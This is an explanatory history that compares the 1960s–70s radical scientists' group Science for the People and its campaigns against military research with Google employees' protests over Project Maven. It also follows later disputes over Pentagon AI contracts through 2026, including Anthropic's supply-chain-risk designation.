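# Science for the People as a precedent for tech-worker activism against military AI

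## What was Science for the People, and why was it founded?

Science for the People was an organisation of radical American scientists that grew out of the movement against the Vietnam War. Four physicists founded it in 1969, and its members campaigned against military research in their own profession. In 2018, Google employees similarly protested against their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Both groups had skills that the military wanted, so unlike outside protesters, they could refuse to do the work.

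### Physics and military money

The physicists' quarrel stemmed from how the country paid for science. Federal funding for research and scientific education rose from $50 million in 1939 to nearly $15 billion in 1970, according to *Disrupting Science* (Moore, 2007), a study of scientists' protest movements. Between 1947 and 1960, most federal science funding came from the Department of Defense.

Those figures cover every science. In physics, military money reached subjects with no obvious military use. The Army Signal Corps helped pay for Robert Dicke's group at Princeton to test theories of gravity in the late 1950s, and the Office of Naval Research did so through the 1960s. High-energy physicists also often thanked military agencies in their papers. According to *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016), the sponsors were so permissive that Dicke's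 group often followed up a new idea first and reported the results afterwards. Congress barred such funding with the Mansfield Amendment of 1970, which required research funded by the Defense Department to have "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function".

A physicist in 1967 could be funded by the Navy without ever working on weapons. Moore notes that some who did work on weapons considered it patriotic. Critics thought military funding was so widespread that the whole field, not just the weapons laboratories, had reason to stay on good terms with the Pentagon.

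### A rejected letter and the Schwartz amendment

Charles Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, came late to politics. He spent the summer of 1962 as a junior recruit to JASON, a group of elite academic scientists who advised the Pentagon in secret, and came home comfortable with official thinking about the war. In *Charles Schwartz*, an oral-history interview (Aaserud, 1987), he said that a brother's death in a plane accident in 1966 set off a reassessment. He signed a petition against the war, withheld part of his taxes and then turned to his own profession.

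In the first half of 1967, Schwartz wrote to *Physics Today*, the monthly magazine of the American Institute of Physics, urging fellow physicists to discuss Vietnam and their own part in it. The editors rejected the letter. Schwartz saw this as political censorship, since the magazine had recently printed a photograph of Charles Townes, president of the American Physical Society (APS), introducing President Lyndon Johnson as a surprise speaker at a society meeting. Schwartz thought the physicists had already taken a side by giving Johnson the platform. The editors rejected the word "censorship" and said they had only kept to the magazine's purpose of spreading knowledge of physics. But R. Hobart Ellis acknowledged in *What We Are Not Against*, an August 1968 editorial in *Physics Today*, that the refusal "put the whole matter in motion".

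After a fruitless hearing before the APS Council, Schwartz read the society's rules and found that 1% of the members could propose a change to its constitution. The society had about 24,000 members, and 248 signed the proposal. The amendment, as printed in Physics Today's *APS to Consider Whether It Should Discuss Public Issues* in November 1967, would let members put a resolution on "any matter of concern to the society" to a postal vote. The ballots would come with a summary of the arguments on each side, and a simple majority of those voting would pass the resolution. Adopting the amendment itself would take two thirds of the votes.

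The amendment did not mention the Vietnam War. Its most contentious point was who would decide what counted as a matter of concern. The magazine's editors presumed that the Council would. In a January 1968 letter, *For the Schwartz amendment*, Schwartz answered that any question supported by 1% of the members qualified automatically, since the purpose was to let members act without the Council. He argued that physicists should face the war because they shared responsibility for it with everyone else and because others would read their silence as consent, but he did not claim that they had special expertise on it.

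The opponents had a serious case. In December 1967, Physics Today's *Controversy Warms as APS Sets Public-Issue Session* quoted Eugene Wigner of Princeton, who thought it "a corruption of democracy" for every society to take up politics regardless of why it was formed. Jay Orear, chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, replied in the same report that many political decisions now rested partly on scientific considerations, and that scientists had a duty to share what they knew with those who needed it. The argument filled the magazine's letters pages. Sponsler and Dank wrote in favour. Dank argued that public support for physics came from the prestige science had won since 1945, so it was right for physicists to speak about the consequences of their work. Frederick Seitz, of the National Academy of Sciences, warned that general political debate would cause the journals to lose their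 professional character and fall under the control of editors with their own causes. He argued that physicists with political views could reach more people through the ordinary press. Karl Darrow, the society's former secretary, worried that votes on matters unconnected with physics might endanger the society's tax exemption, and said each vote would cost about $2,000. He added that anyone who wanted to poll the members could already do so at private expense, using the printed membership list.

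The society had long tried to stay neutral. *The American Physical Society's Defense of Human Rights* (Gerjuoy, 2015) traces this to the founders, who wanted to keep out of public affairs that did not directly concern the profession. In 1948 the society nonetheless publicly attacked the House Un-American Activities Committee for its treatment of the physicist Edward Condon, but it was then defending a colleague and former president. Vietnam was different because members disagreed about it as citizens, and Schwartz's rule would have let a bare majority of those who returned their ballots speak for all 24,000. Richard Hahn of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who favoured public discussion, recognised this problem and suggested requiring a two-thirds majority for resolutions as well.

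By April 1968, Physics Today's editors had spent three months printing at least part of nearly every letter on the APS amendment. They stopped because most writers were now repeating one another, as they explained in *Discussing the APS amendment*. The ballots went out that year in the same envelope as a Council statement opposing the amendment. Schmidt, Montgomery and colleagues protested in *Electioneering at the polls*. Nine of the signatories were physicists at Pittsburgh, including some opponents of the amendment, who wanted the vote declared invalid and held again. The Council replied that it had no guidelines to follow because no amendment had ever before come from a members' petition.

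The amendment failed. APS News' *Consciousness Raising* (2000), the society's own account, gives no tally and attributes the result to members' belief that the society should not take public stands on social issues. Schwartz remembered substantial support and told Aaserud that many of the votes against probably came from fear of offending the people who funded physics. The letters do not show which explanation is right, since Seitz's and Darrow's objections would have made sense even in a field without military money. Schwartz tried once more through Robert March, a physicist at Wisconsin, who proposed adding the betterment of humanity to the society's stated purpose. The members rejected that too.

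### The New York meeting

In the autumn of 1968 Martin Perl of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center suggested a separate organisation, on the model of the radical caucuses that had sprung up in other disciplines. Schwartz had mixed feelings, because conservative colleagues had been telling him all along to take his politics elsewhere. He agreed all the same. With Marc Ross of Michigan and Michael Goldhaber of Rockefeller University they called a meeting during the APS gathering in New York early in 1969. (The society's own account puts it in January, the magazine's report in February.)

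At least 400 members came to the society's business meeting to demand that it move its 1970 meeting out of Chicago, where police had beaten demonstrators at the Democratic convention the previous summer. John Bardeen, the outgoing president, brought a lawyer and a parliamentarian. He thought the society should discuss political issues without taking stands on them, a position between Schwartz's and Wigner's. That night about 300 people attended the organisers' caucus, and more than 100 paid $5 on the spot to join Scientists for Social and Political Action. Twenty chapters were at work by 1 March, according to Physics Today's *Activist Groups Seek Ways To Bring Science into Politics*.

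The founders had not agreed on what kind of group they were starting. Schwartz told Aaserud that Perl gave the first speech and said the group would not be radical, and that he himself spoke second and said he thought it would be. They did not resolve the disagreement then. This is one participant's memory after eighteen years, but it fits what happened next.

### March 4, 1969

While the physicists were organising in New York, a second protest was forming at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where three physics graduate students had started it the previous autumn. One of them recalled in Inside Higher Ed (2019) that the original idea was a real strike, in which scientists would withhold their services from the government, and especially the military, until the war ended. Sympathetic professors would not go that far. In December 1968 fifty senior faculty members, including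 the heads of physics, chemistry and biology, signed what became the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968). They proposed turning research away from military technology and towards environmental and social problems, opposed the planned anti-ballistic-missile system, and asked colleagues to stop research for one day, March 4, to discuss these issues in public.

Because they disagreed over tactics, the students formed the Science Action Coordinating Committee and the faculty formed the Union of Concerned Scientists. Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power*, an excerpt from a book review, describes a truce in which the professors persuaded the university to endorse a day of reflection, and students could attend it or strike on their own terms. In its *March Fourth Student Statement*, the student group asked researchers to stop work "not because your work is, in itself, objectionable"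 but to protest the context in which they did it.

Eighteen other professors publicly opposed the stoppage. In *Public Statement*, Abkowitz, Bloomfield and colleagues (1969) welcomed the discussions but argued that stopping research would appear to prejudge the debate. They wrote that it would also suggest that research at MIT was antisocial, when nearly all of it was either pure science or plainly useful, and that research could not be stopped and restarted at will. Their defence of the research was fair to most of the people the organisers were asking to stop, and the students had partly conceded it. But it did not address the laboratories MIT also ran, where, as the students pointed out, the university earned income from classified weapons work.

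*Harvard Scientists Might Cancel Classes in Sympathy With Strike*, a February 1969 news report, said that 28 colleges and universities planned to take part in the strike. About half of MIT's students joined in the day's discussions. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, 80 of the 1,200 scientists worked double shifts to make up for research lost elsewhere.

The new physicists' organisation had not called the stoppage, but its first newsletter urged members to take part and to publicise the group while doing so. Of the two MIT groups involved, the student organiser had expected his own to last and the professors' to fade once they returned to their laboratories. Instead, the students graduated and moved away within months, while the professors' group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, had steady leaders in the physicists Henry Kendall and Kurt Gottfried and still exists.

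### A "nonorganization"

Herb Fox, a member, called the group a "nonorganization" in *History of SESPA*, which he wrote for its magazine in December 1970. The group had no officers or membership requirements. Voluntary dues paid for a newsletter that printed every signed article submitted, and chapters chose their own causes and methods. Fox recounts that engineers and scientists from other fields joined after March 4, and the group expanded its name to Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action (SESPA). In Boston, a group from industry took leaflets and petitions to shopping centres and got onto all three main television channels. Other chapters chose local targets, and from the autumn of 1969 members circulated a pledge not to take part in war research.

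This looseness let the group spread quickly. It also meant that nobody had the authority to settle the question Perl and Schwartz had left open, so whoever did the work set the direction. Perl ran the newsletter at first, but after some months the Boston chapter offered to take it over. According to Schwartz, that handover marked the group's turn into a much more radical organisation.

The Boston members became known in December 1969, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's largest general scientific society, met in their city. With students and other groups, they staged protests and presented papers at a symposium on "The Sorry State of Science". At this and later AAAS meetings, activists picketed, made impromptu speeches and interrupted sessions, and in the early 1970s police arrested several of them. According to Fox, the Boston chapter was larger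 and livelier after the 1969 meeting and had a second name, Science for the People. In the summer of 1970 the newsletter became a magazine with that name, and members distributed about 5,000 copies of the August issue. By December there were groups in ten cities.

Early covers showed a raised red fist behind a hand holding a beaker. When Perl saw the fist, he told Schwartz that he wanted nothing more to do with the organisation. Schwartz was content with the split. He had already turned down an invitation to make the group a branch of the Federation of American Scientists, which he regarded as one more Washington lobby. According to an article excerpted on Bunk, the magazine's writers held that scientists could no longer keep up a posture of objectivity, because governments and companies would put even their purest work to use. This position went much further than the 1967 amendment, which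 had called only for a vote. Moore contrasts the radicals of the late 1960s, who wanted to restructure society as a whole, with two earlier movements. Pacifist scientists of the early 1950s had appealed to the individual conscience, and the scientists who publicised the dangers of nuclear fallout later in that decade had trusted an informed public to decide well.

### Later years and revival

Within a few years biologists outnumbered physicists among the active members, and the group's causes changed too. The magazine's writers took up genetic engineering, health care, sexism and racism in science, nuclear power, and sociobiology, the attempt to explain social behaviour by evolution. Members also sought scientific exchanges with Vietnam, China, Cuba and Nicaragua. *About SftP*, the revived group's own summary, describes the original as Marxist in its analysis and non-hierarchical in how it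 governed itself. Schwartz doubted that the membership was ever very large, but marvelled that volunteers kept the magazine going for almost two decades. It closed in 1989. A conference at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in April 2014 began a revival, and in February 2018 nearly a hundred people met in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to give the new organisation bylaws and a formal structure. They relaunched the magazine online that July with a special issue on geoengineering, and the first regular issue followed in May 2019.

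## How did it oppose military research, and what did that change?

SESPA's members asked scientists to refuse military research, pressured the laboratories that did it, and publicised which academics advised the Pentagon. Several changes they wanted came about in the early 1970s, but many other people were also pushing for them, and most of the gains had faded by 1981.

### The pledge

Berkeley students came up with the pledge against war research, according to Schwartz. Signers promised to "not participate in war research" or weapons production, and to counsel their students and urge their colleagues "to do the same" (Fischer, 1970, *Two Views of the Pledge*). Members took the pledge to scientific meetings, and on March 4, 1970, the first anniversary of the research stoppage, 100 more people signed it at Berkeley. Schwartz (1970), in *Report of Activities from Berkeley*, called the signing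 the highlight of a day that most of the previous year's establishment speakers had skipped.

Herb Fox, a leading organiser of the Boston chapter, thought the pledge was a mistake. He told Schwartz that signing was an individual act that required no organising, and that it removed critical scientists from the places where resistance was needed. He also thought it reinforced the myth that scientists decide what they work on and how others use the results. Fox argued that nobody would ask a steelworker to take such a pledge just because his steel might end up as tank armour. He thought the steelworker and the physicist should both organise to change the society that directed science.

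Schwartz conceded that radical scientists were probably already doing something more forceful than the pledge. He meant it for the many students and professors who had never considered that they had a choice between war work and work that benefited people. The pledge would present them with that choice, and some might join.

Schwartz's own experience supports Fox's point about control. He had long held an Air Force contract and did not think he was doing weapons research. When the Mansfield Amendment limited the Pentagon to research with a military purpose, he wrote to ask whether his work still qualified. The contract officer assured him that it was vital to military programmes but said that the details were classified. Schwartz told Aaserud that he gave up the contract. A physicist who cannot find out what his work is for cannot be sure of keeping a promise to avoid war research. But Schwartz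 was right that many scientists had never asked, and he gave up his own contract only because he had asked about its purpose.

Lee Grodzins, the MIT physicist who chaired the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected to the pledge for a different reason. "Absolute things like this pledge don't interest us," he said in The Harvard Crimson's *Science Group Will Picket Research I-Labs*. He suspected that none of his members would work on MIRV, a system that put several warheads on one missile, but that about nine-tenths would work on laser missile defence. The pledge excluded people who judged weapons case by case. They could sign a narrower one in the 1980s, when almost 7,000 scientists and engineers promised to boycott research for President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence, according to Sojourners' *Defying the Laws of Physics*.

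### Pressure on the laboratories

The University of California ran the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, 40 miles from the Berkeley campus. In the late 1960s, physics students suggested picketing it, and for several weeks they and Schwartz stood in the road early in the morning, handing leaflets into cars. On April 15, 1970, SESPA led 500 antiwar demonstrators to the gates.

Talking to the staff was harder. The laboratory's director refused requests for meetings, even from conservative professors. Six people drove out to have lunch in the unclassified cafeteria, but met a full security alert. When they protested to the university's president, Charles Hitch, he quoted laboratory rules against political activity. By that summer, Schwartz could report only one town meeting in Livermore and a few personal contacts.

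The faculty was then debating whether the university should keep its ties to Livermore and Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory. Most liberal professors wanted to cut them, but SESPA's Berkeley members wanted closer ones, hoping to give the work a more humane direction. This was unexpected from the group that had started the pledge, but it addressed Fox's worry about critics leaving. If the university withdrew, the people at Livermore would hear even less from anyone who disagreed with them.

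A separate dispute arose at the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory, which did no weapons work but depended on the Atomic Energy Commission for funding. In November 1969 managers refused to let employees hold a lunchtime meeting about the war in the auditorium. The director set up a committee and then ruled that meetings could cover only technical topics related to the laboratory's mission. Many staff were outraged, but others feared that free speech would bring the riots and budget cuts that campuses had seen. Schwartz, who worked there in the summers, announced a series of talks on science and society anyway, and the director locked the auditorium. Schwartz recalled that the laboratory relaxed its policy a year or two later, after it had dropped him.

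In New York, SESPA tried to "denude" the Riverside Research Institute laboratory of technical staff, as Fox put it. Tamiment Library's *Demonstration Against Nuclear Weapons Research* (1970) records a protest there on August 6, the 25th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. New York members also planned a picket at MIT's Instrumentation Laboratories, where engineers were developing the guidance system for MIRV. Roderick Wallace, a graduate student at Columbia, urged the researchers to give up the work and their security clearances, and said SESPA would help them find other jobs.

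This was the movement's most direct attempt at leverage, meaning workers' power to hurt an employer, but it came at a bad time. Science for the People (December 1970) quoted an MIT dean's estimate that 60,000 of the country's million engineers were out of work. Of 800 people NASA had laid off in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 130 had not found jobs. The magazine's writers worried that unemployed engineers would lobby for more military spending. Fox said the Riverside campaign was still going on but reported no resignations. With so many engineers looking for work, an employer could probably have replaced any who left.

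### Exposing JASON

JASON's advisers were much harder to replace. Their work on Vietnam became widely known in 1971, when the *New York Times* published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the war. In the summer of 1966, JASON physicists had studied the bombing of North Vietnam at the request of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. *JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023) reports that the physicists concluded the bombing had caused very high casualties but had done little to reduce traffic on the Ho Chi Minh trail, the jungle routes that supplied communist forces in the South.

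They proposed an electronic barrier instead. Barbed wire and minefields would run inland from the coast. Further west, across the mountains to Laos, sensors would detect sound, ground vibration, heat and metal. The sensors sent their signals to an air base in Thailand, where IBM computers located the enemy for aircraft to bomb. The plan called for about twenty million small mines a month and huge numbers of other bomblets, according to a passage reprinted in *European Confrontation Spoils Jason's Summer Vacation* (Weinrub, 1972). McNamara approved construction in September 1966. In another report, Freeman Dyson and three other physicists advised against using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam, because there were few suitable targets and the war might escalate.

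On April 24, 1972, SESPA members joined New York professors and students to occupy Columbia's physics building because several Columbia physicists belonged to JASON. Four days later, about 40 students forced their way in and drove the protesters out, according to UPI's *Students Evict Protesters* (1972).

The protests then spread to Europe, without direction from SESPA. On June 13 Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate, came to the Collège de France in Paris to lecture on quarks. When the audience asked about JASON, he replied "I am not free to answer", and he left the hall after nineteen minutes. In July students at a summer school in Corsica wanted Sidney Drell of Stanford to discuss JASON before he taught physics. Drell walked out, and the director closed the school a week early, calling the demand a violation of academic freedom. In Trieste that September, protesters occupied a lecture hall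 and fought with police.

American physicists were less willing to condemn their colleagues. About sixty people, nearly everyone at a summer school in Varenna, Italy, signed a statement against scientists who had helped wage the war. When activists circulated it at a conference in Illinois with more than 700 participants, 21 signed, most of them European. Weinrub suggested that the Americans feared JASON's influence, advised the military themselves or were hiding behind political innocence. He did not consider that some might have disagreed with the statement.

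SESPA's Berkeley chapter published the booklet *Science Against the People* in December 1972. Schwartz and several students had interviewed JASON members, sent them the write-ups for correction and printed many of their replies. The introduction presented JASON as one example of how elite scientists helped carry out major policies without the public's knowledge or consent (Science for the People, 1972).

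JASON's members had several answers. Dyson said that he had only advised against nuclear weapons and was proud of it. Edwin Salpeter, an astronomer, said that working with the military was a dilemma for anyone devoted to peace, but that JASON had hoped to prevent a nuclear war. Marvin Goldberger, a former chairman of its steering committee, said that the physicists had meant the barrier to replace the bombing, and he blamed the military for using it in addition. Two Columbia members, Henry Foley and Malvin Ruderman, took out a full-page advertisement in the student newspaper, arguing that members chose their own problems and that military research would continue without them.

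The New York protesters replied in Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* (1972). They pointed out that McNamara had ordered the barrier study. They thought JASON had rejected the bombing because it was not breaking North Vietnam's will to fight, not because it was inhumane. They argued that members had little independence if they could oppose one weapon only by designing another. The protesters also rejected the claim that the work would go on regardless. They quoted a congressman who had warned against alienating young scientists, and argued that academics could change military policy by refusing together.

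Goldberger's defence supports the critics on one important point, because he concedes that JASON could not control how the Pentagon used its idea. George Kistiakowsky, a veteran science adviser, had worked on the barrier in the hope of winding down the war. When the military used it to do the opposite, he quietly resigned from government service, as Bridger (2011) recounts in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*. JASON's claim about nuclear weapons is harder to judge. Defence analysts were already worried about escalation, so the physicists may have reinforced a decision the government would have made anyway.

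The campaign also targeted individual scientists. In November 1972 the magazine reprinted a French leaflet that listed more than forty members as "war professors" and accused them all of taking part directly in genocide. The list did not distinguish Dyson from the designers of the barrier, and it even included Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists. Hal Lewis, who had become JASON's chairman in 1966, complained to Schwartz that naming members had exposed them to harassment, including "anonymous phone calls threatening the lives of children". Schwartz and his co-author Martin Brown answered that the killing of millions of Asians, which JASON had "deliberately facilitated", justified publishing the names. There was a good case for holding government advisers publicly accountable for their work, but the scale of the war did not answer Lewis's complaint about threats to children,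 whoever made the calls.

### Which results can the protests claim?

In 1969 SESPA members opposed the planned anti-ballistic-missile system. There was a march on the White House, and a poll at the APS meeting in Washington went four to one against the system. Three years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. SESPA probably contributed little to this. The poll suggests that most physicists already opposed the system, and some of President Nixon's own science advisers did so publicly. *Physics Today*'s editor noted that some people credited the arms agreements to studies by JASON members.

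**Military funding.** The Mansfield Amendment came closer to what the radicals wanted because it forced the Pentagon to justify each project by its military purpose. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981) lists it among the results of the protests, but shows only that Congress passed it soon after them. The law had an immediate effect, but Congress soon weakened it by requiring only that research have a "potential relationship" to a military function in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. In 1979 the Carter administration interpreted that phrase so broadly that almost any research could qualify.

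The Pentagon's spending on basic research also fell and then rose. By the mid-1970s it had fallen by nearly half, after inflation, from its peak in 1965 and 1966. That peak came before SESPA existed, so protest can explain only part of the fall. Spending then rose by about 8% a year, to more than $500 million in 1981. Universities gained most. In the three years after 1976, the Pentagon's support for their research grew by nearly 70%, compared with 30% for basic research as a whole. By 1980 Cornell, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, all former centres of antiwar protest, were competing for shares of a $200 million microchip programme.

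**University laboratories.** MIT gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory (by then renamed the Draper Laboratory), Cornell sold its aeronautical laboratory, and Princeton arranged to end its lease to the Institute for Defense Analyses, JASON's parent body. Campus protest clearly influenced these decisions heavily, but SESPA was a small part of that protest. In November 1969, for example, 375 people blockaded an MIT weapons laboratory until police with clubs and dogs dispersed them. A coalition of about 25 Boston radical groups organised the blockade, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Police Rout NAC Pickets in Protest* (1969).

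Separation did not stop the research, which continued at Draper, and Bridger asks whether the critics had pushed it beyond the reach of anyone who might restrain it. Some protesters had expected this. When Stanford's trustees announced in May 1969 that they would end all ties with the Stanford Research Institute, activists called the statement arrogant and demanded an end to the "lethal research" itself, according to a flyer in A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive*. The University of California kept Livermore, so nobody tested the Berkeley members' idea that closer ties would change the lab.

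At Stony Brook, a state university in New York, SESPA did play a leading part in opposing military research, according to Science for the People's *Chapter Reports* (1972). In April 1972 the faculty senate voted 70 to 31 to ban new applications for Pentagon grants. The university's president put off any change, and opponents objected that only about 100 of some 850 eligible professors had voted. They had reason to doubt that the vote was representative, because after the senate passed a similar ban in 1970, the faculty rejected it by 270 to 188 in a postal vote. The money at stake was about $200,000, out of $17 million in federal research funds.

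The activists' influence is easiest to trace in the American Physical Society (APS). After the protests of 1969, its leaders agreed to a Forum on Physics and Society, and *Physics Today* began publishing arguments about the war. By 1972 the Forum had about 2,000 members and a budget of $4,200. It held sessions on missile defence and JASON, and paid for two physicists a year to work for members of Congress. Martin Perl, who had left SESPA over its radicalism, concentrated on the Forum. Schwartz thought the Forum was meant to bring critics under the establishment's control.

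He had some grounds for this. In 1972 the Forum invited William Davidon, a pacifist and SESPA member, to speak on the responsibility of scientists. His abstract suggested "inactivating equipment intended for killing or harming people", and the society's leaders refused to print it. The Forum's chairman objected that Davidon was advocating sabotage, not inciting it, and that members could judge the idea for themselves. Another speaker handed out photocopies of the abstract at the meeting.

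JASON had trouble recruiting for much of the 1970s, and some of its more liberal members stopped taking part. By 1981 it seemed to be growing again. Schwartz told Aaserud in 1987 that JASON's work had continued largely unchanged. He said he had wanted to teach the public to treat scientists who work for powerful institutions as political actors, and had never expected to destroy the group.

### What it cost the members

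Schwartz was punished several times for his activism. In the spring of 1970, he said he would teach students only if they promised to think about the consequences of using their knowledge. A faculty committee found that he had set an ideological condition for attending class, and the chancellor formally reprimanded him. SESPA (1971) reported that his pay was also docked as a disciplinary measure.

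In 1973 a judge found that the Berkeley laboratory had removed Schwartz from his summer post for his political activities, in violation of his constitutional rights, and ordered it to reinstate him with back pay, as Schwartz (1973) announced in *SESPA Activist Wins Court Case*. He later said that he never got the job back. After giving up his Air Force contract, he had almost no outside research money, and so no graduate students doing research with him. But he had tenure, and he told Aaserud that he had nothing real to complain about.

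Members without that protection risked more. Police arrested the biologist Deborah Solomon and others during the Riverside campaign. SESPA said that many members in industry faced harassment and several lost their jobs, but it did not name them or their employers. In December 1970 the group asked the AAAS to support a defence fund for scientists in trouble over their activism, but the proposal failed without discussion.

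## What have tech workers done about military AI since 2018?

The Google employees who opposed Project Maven had no union, and in September 2017 they began by complaining through the company's official channels. In June 2018 Google agreed not to renew the Maven contract. Eight years later it signed a much broader agreement with the Pentagon, despite another protest by its staff.

### The Maven campaign

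*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google supplied image-recognition software for Maven, which formed part of the Pentagon's process for selecting targets. Soon after the employees' protest ended, an organiser who went by Kim described it to Tarnoff, a tech worker and writer. Kim said Google was going to build a system showing military analysts people, vehicles and buildings in real time, on a display like Google Earth.

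At least a dozen teams at Google knew about the Maven contract by January 2018. A group of employees from several divisions took their concerns to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, but the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed the objections. The group then described the project on the company's internal social network. Greene replied that Maven was strictly non-offensive, which persuaded few commenters. The group next helped write an open letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract.

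The letter had 100 signatures after its first night and about 2,500 two days later. A company-wide meeting helped it gain signatures. One employee, who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work, asked what voice staff had apart from the question session. As Kim remembered it, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin answered that the question session was their voice, and that few companies would allow even that. Employees in offices from Seattle to Zurich then started their own efforts. Some kept a list of colleagues who had resigned over Maven, and others asked about the project at every company meeting.

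The employees also had support from outside Google. In April the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, invited workers at companies such as Amazon, IBM and Microsoft to sign a petition asking the whole industry to refuse Pentagon work. In May three academics, Peter Asaro, Lilly Irani and Lucy Suchman, published an open letter backing the employees. Its signers included Terry Winograd, who had been the doctoral adviser of Google co-founder Larry Page. Kim thought the letter had a "massive effect" because it gave the protesters expert backing.

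Managers held three two-hour meetings on Maven, one each for the American, European and Asian offices, and said they were working on ethical principles for military work. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) reported the draft by April 13. By then many employees no longer believed what managers told them about the contract. Managers had called Maven a one-off worth $9 million, but on April 12 the news site Defense One reported that it was a pilot for further work and part of Google's effort to win JEDI, a military cloud contract worth $10 billion. According to Kim, Google privately expected Maven to grow to $250 million a year.

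On June 1, 2018, Greene told staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired. By then, nearly 5,000 employees had signed the letter and dozens had resigned, according to Tarnoff. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, written eight years later, gives roughly 4,000 signatures and several resignations. Kim was an organiser with an interest in showing that protest works. But Google had defended the contract for months before dropping it, and it is hard to see why it would have dropped it without the protest.

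Google afterwards published AI principles with a section on "applications we will not pursue". *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes the section's two main prohibitions: Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Turner, a former research scientist at Google's main AI laboratory, says these principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later that year.

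### Maven without Google

The programme continued after the protesters stopped Google from building the image-recognition software. In an email to staff that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, wrote that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work. He added that the new contractor would use Google's ordinary cloud computing service for some of the workload, and that Google had helped the Pentagon with the transition in a way consistent with Google's principles.

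Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government contracts, now supplies Maven. By April 2026 the Pentagon had made it a core military system with funding for several years, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon's 2026 budget set aside $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, and its 2027 request included $54.6 billion for a single autonomous warfare group. Kim had heard many colleagues argue that if Google did not build the system, someone else would, and they were right about Maven. Kim answered that a refusal at one company encourages workers at others to refuse too, but there is little sign that such refusals slowed Maven.

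Google never gave up military work altogether. In Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019), Walker said it was "frustrating" that people thought the company opposed national security work. Google already had Pentagon contracts for cybersecurity, business automation and detecting deepfakes, and he wanted more, ruling out only direct work on weapons.

### Project Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

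In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract barred the companies from shutting down the service or denying it to particular government bodies. Google says the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. But training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Google's face detection and object tracking tools were available to Israeli departments including the Ministry of Defense.

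In May 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the division, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations, according to *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*. DeepMind had joined Google in 2014 on a promise that the military would never use its AI.

Google instead removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Hassabis later told employees that the principles had not changed, because Google still weighed benefits against harms. Turner objected that a principle is a commitment made in advance, so that nobody can argue it away when breaking it becomes tempting.

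In December 2025 the Pentagon began offering Google's Gemini chatbot to its three million personnel for unclassified work. In *AWU Statement on Google’s Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025), the elected board of the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some of Google's staff, said it was "deeply troubled." The Pentagon then wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful purpose" terms, which let it use a model for anything the law allows. A memo of January 9, 2026 gave the companies 180 days to agree.

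Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February the Pentagon gave the company a few days to drop those limits. Anthropic refused, so the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign companies, and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On October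 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. It was the company's leaders who refused the Pentagon's demand, and the penalty gave other companies a strong reason not to do the same.

### What Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's designation, and Elon Musk's xAI also accepted the terms. Google signed at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

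In one sentence of the deal, both sides agree that Gemini is not meant for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without proper human control, and that it "should not be used for" either, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Legal experts doubt that this binds the Pentagon. "Should not" expresses an expectation, not a duty, and another clause denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

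That leaves the law as the main limit, and the law has gaps on surveillance. Agencies may not search Americans' private communications at will, but they can buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system assemble it into profiles. A prohibition on unlawful surveillance would not stop this. In discussing OpenAI's agreement, Lawfare argued that once "any lawful use" is the starting point, a company has to justify and negotiate for every piece of oversight.

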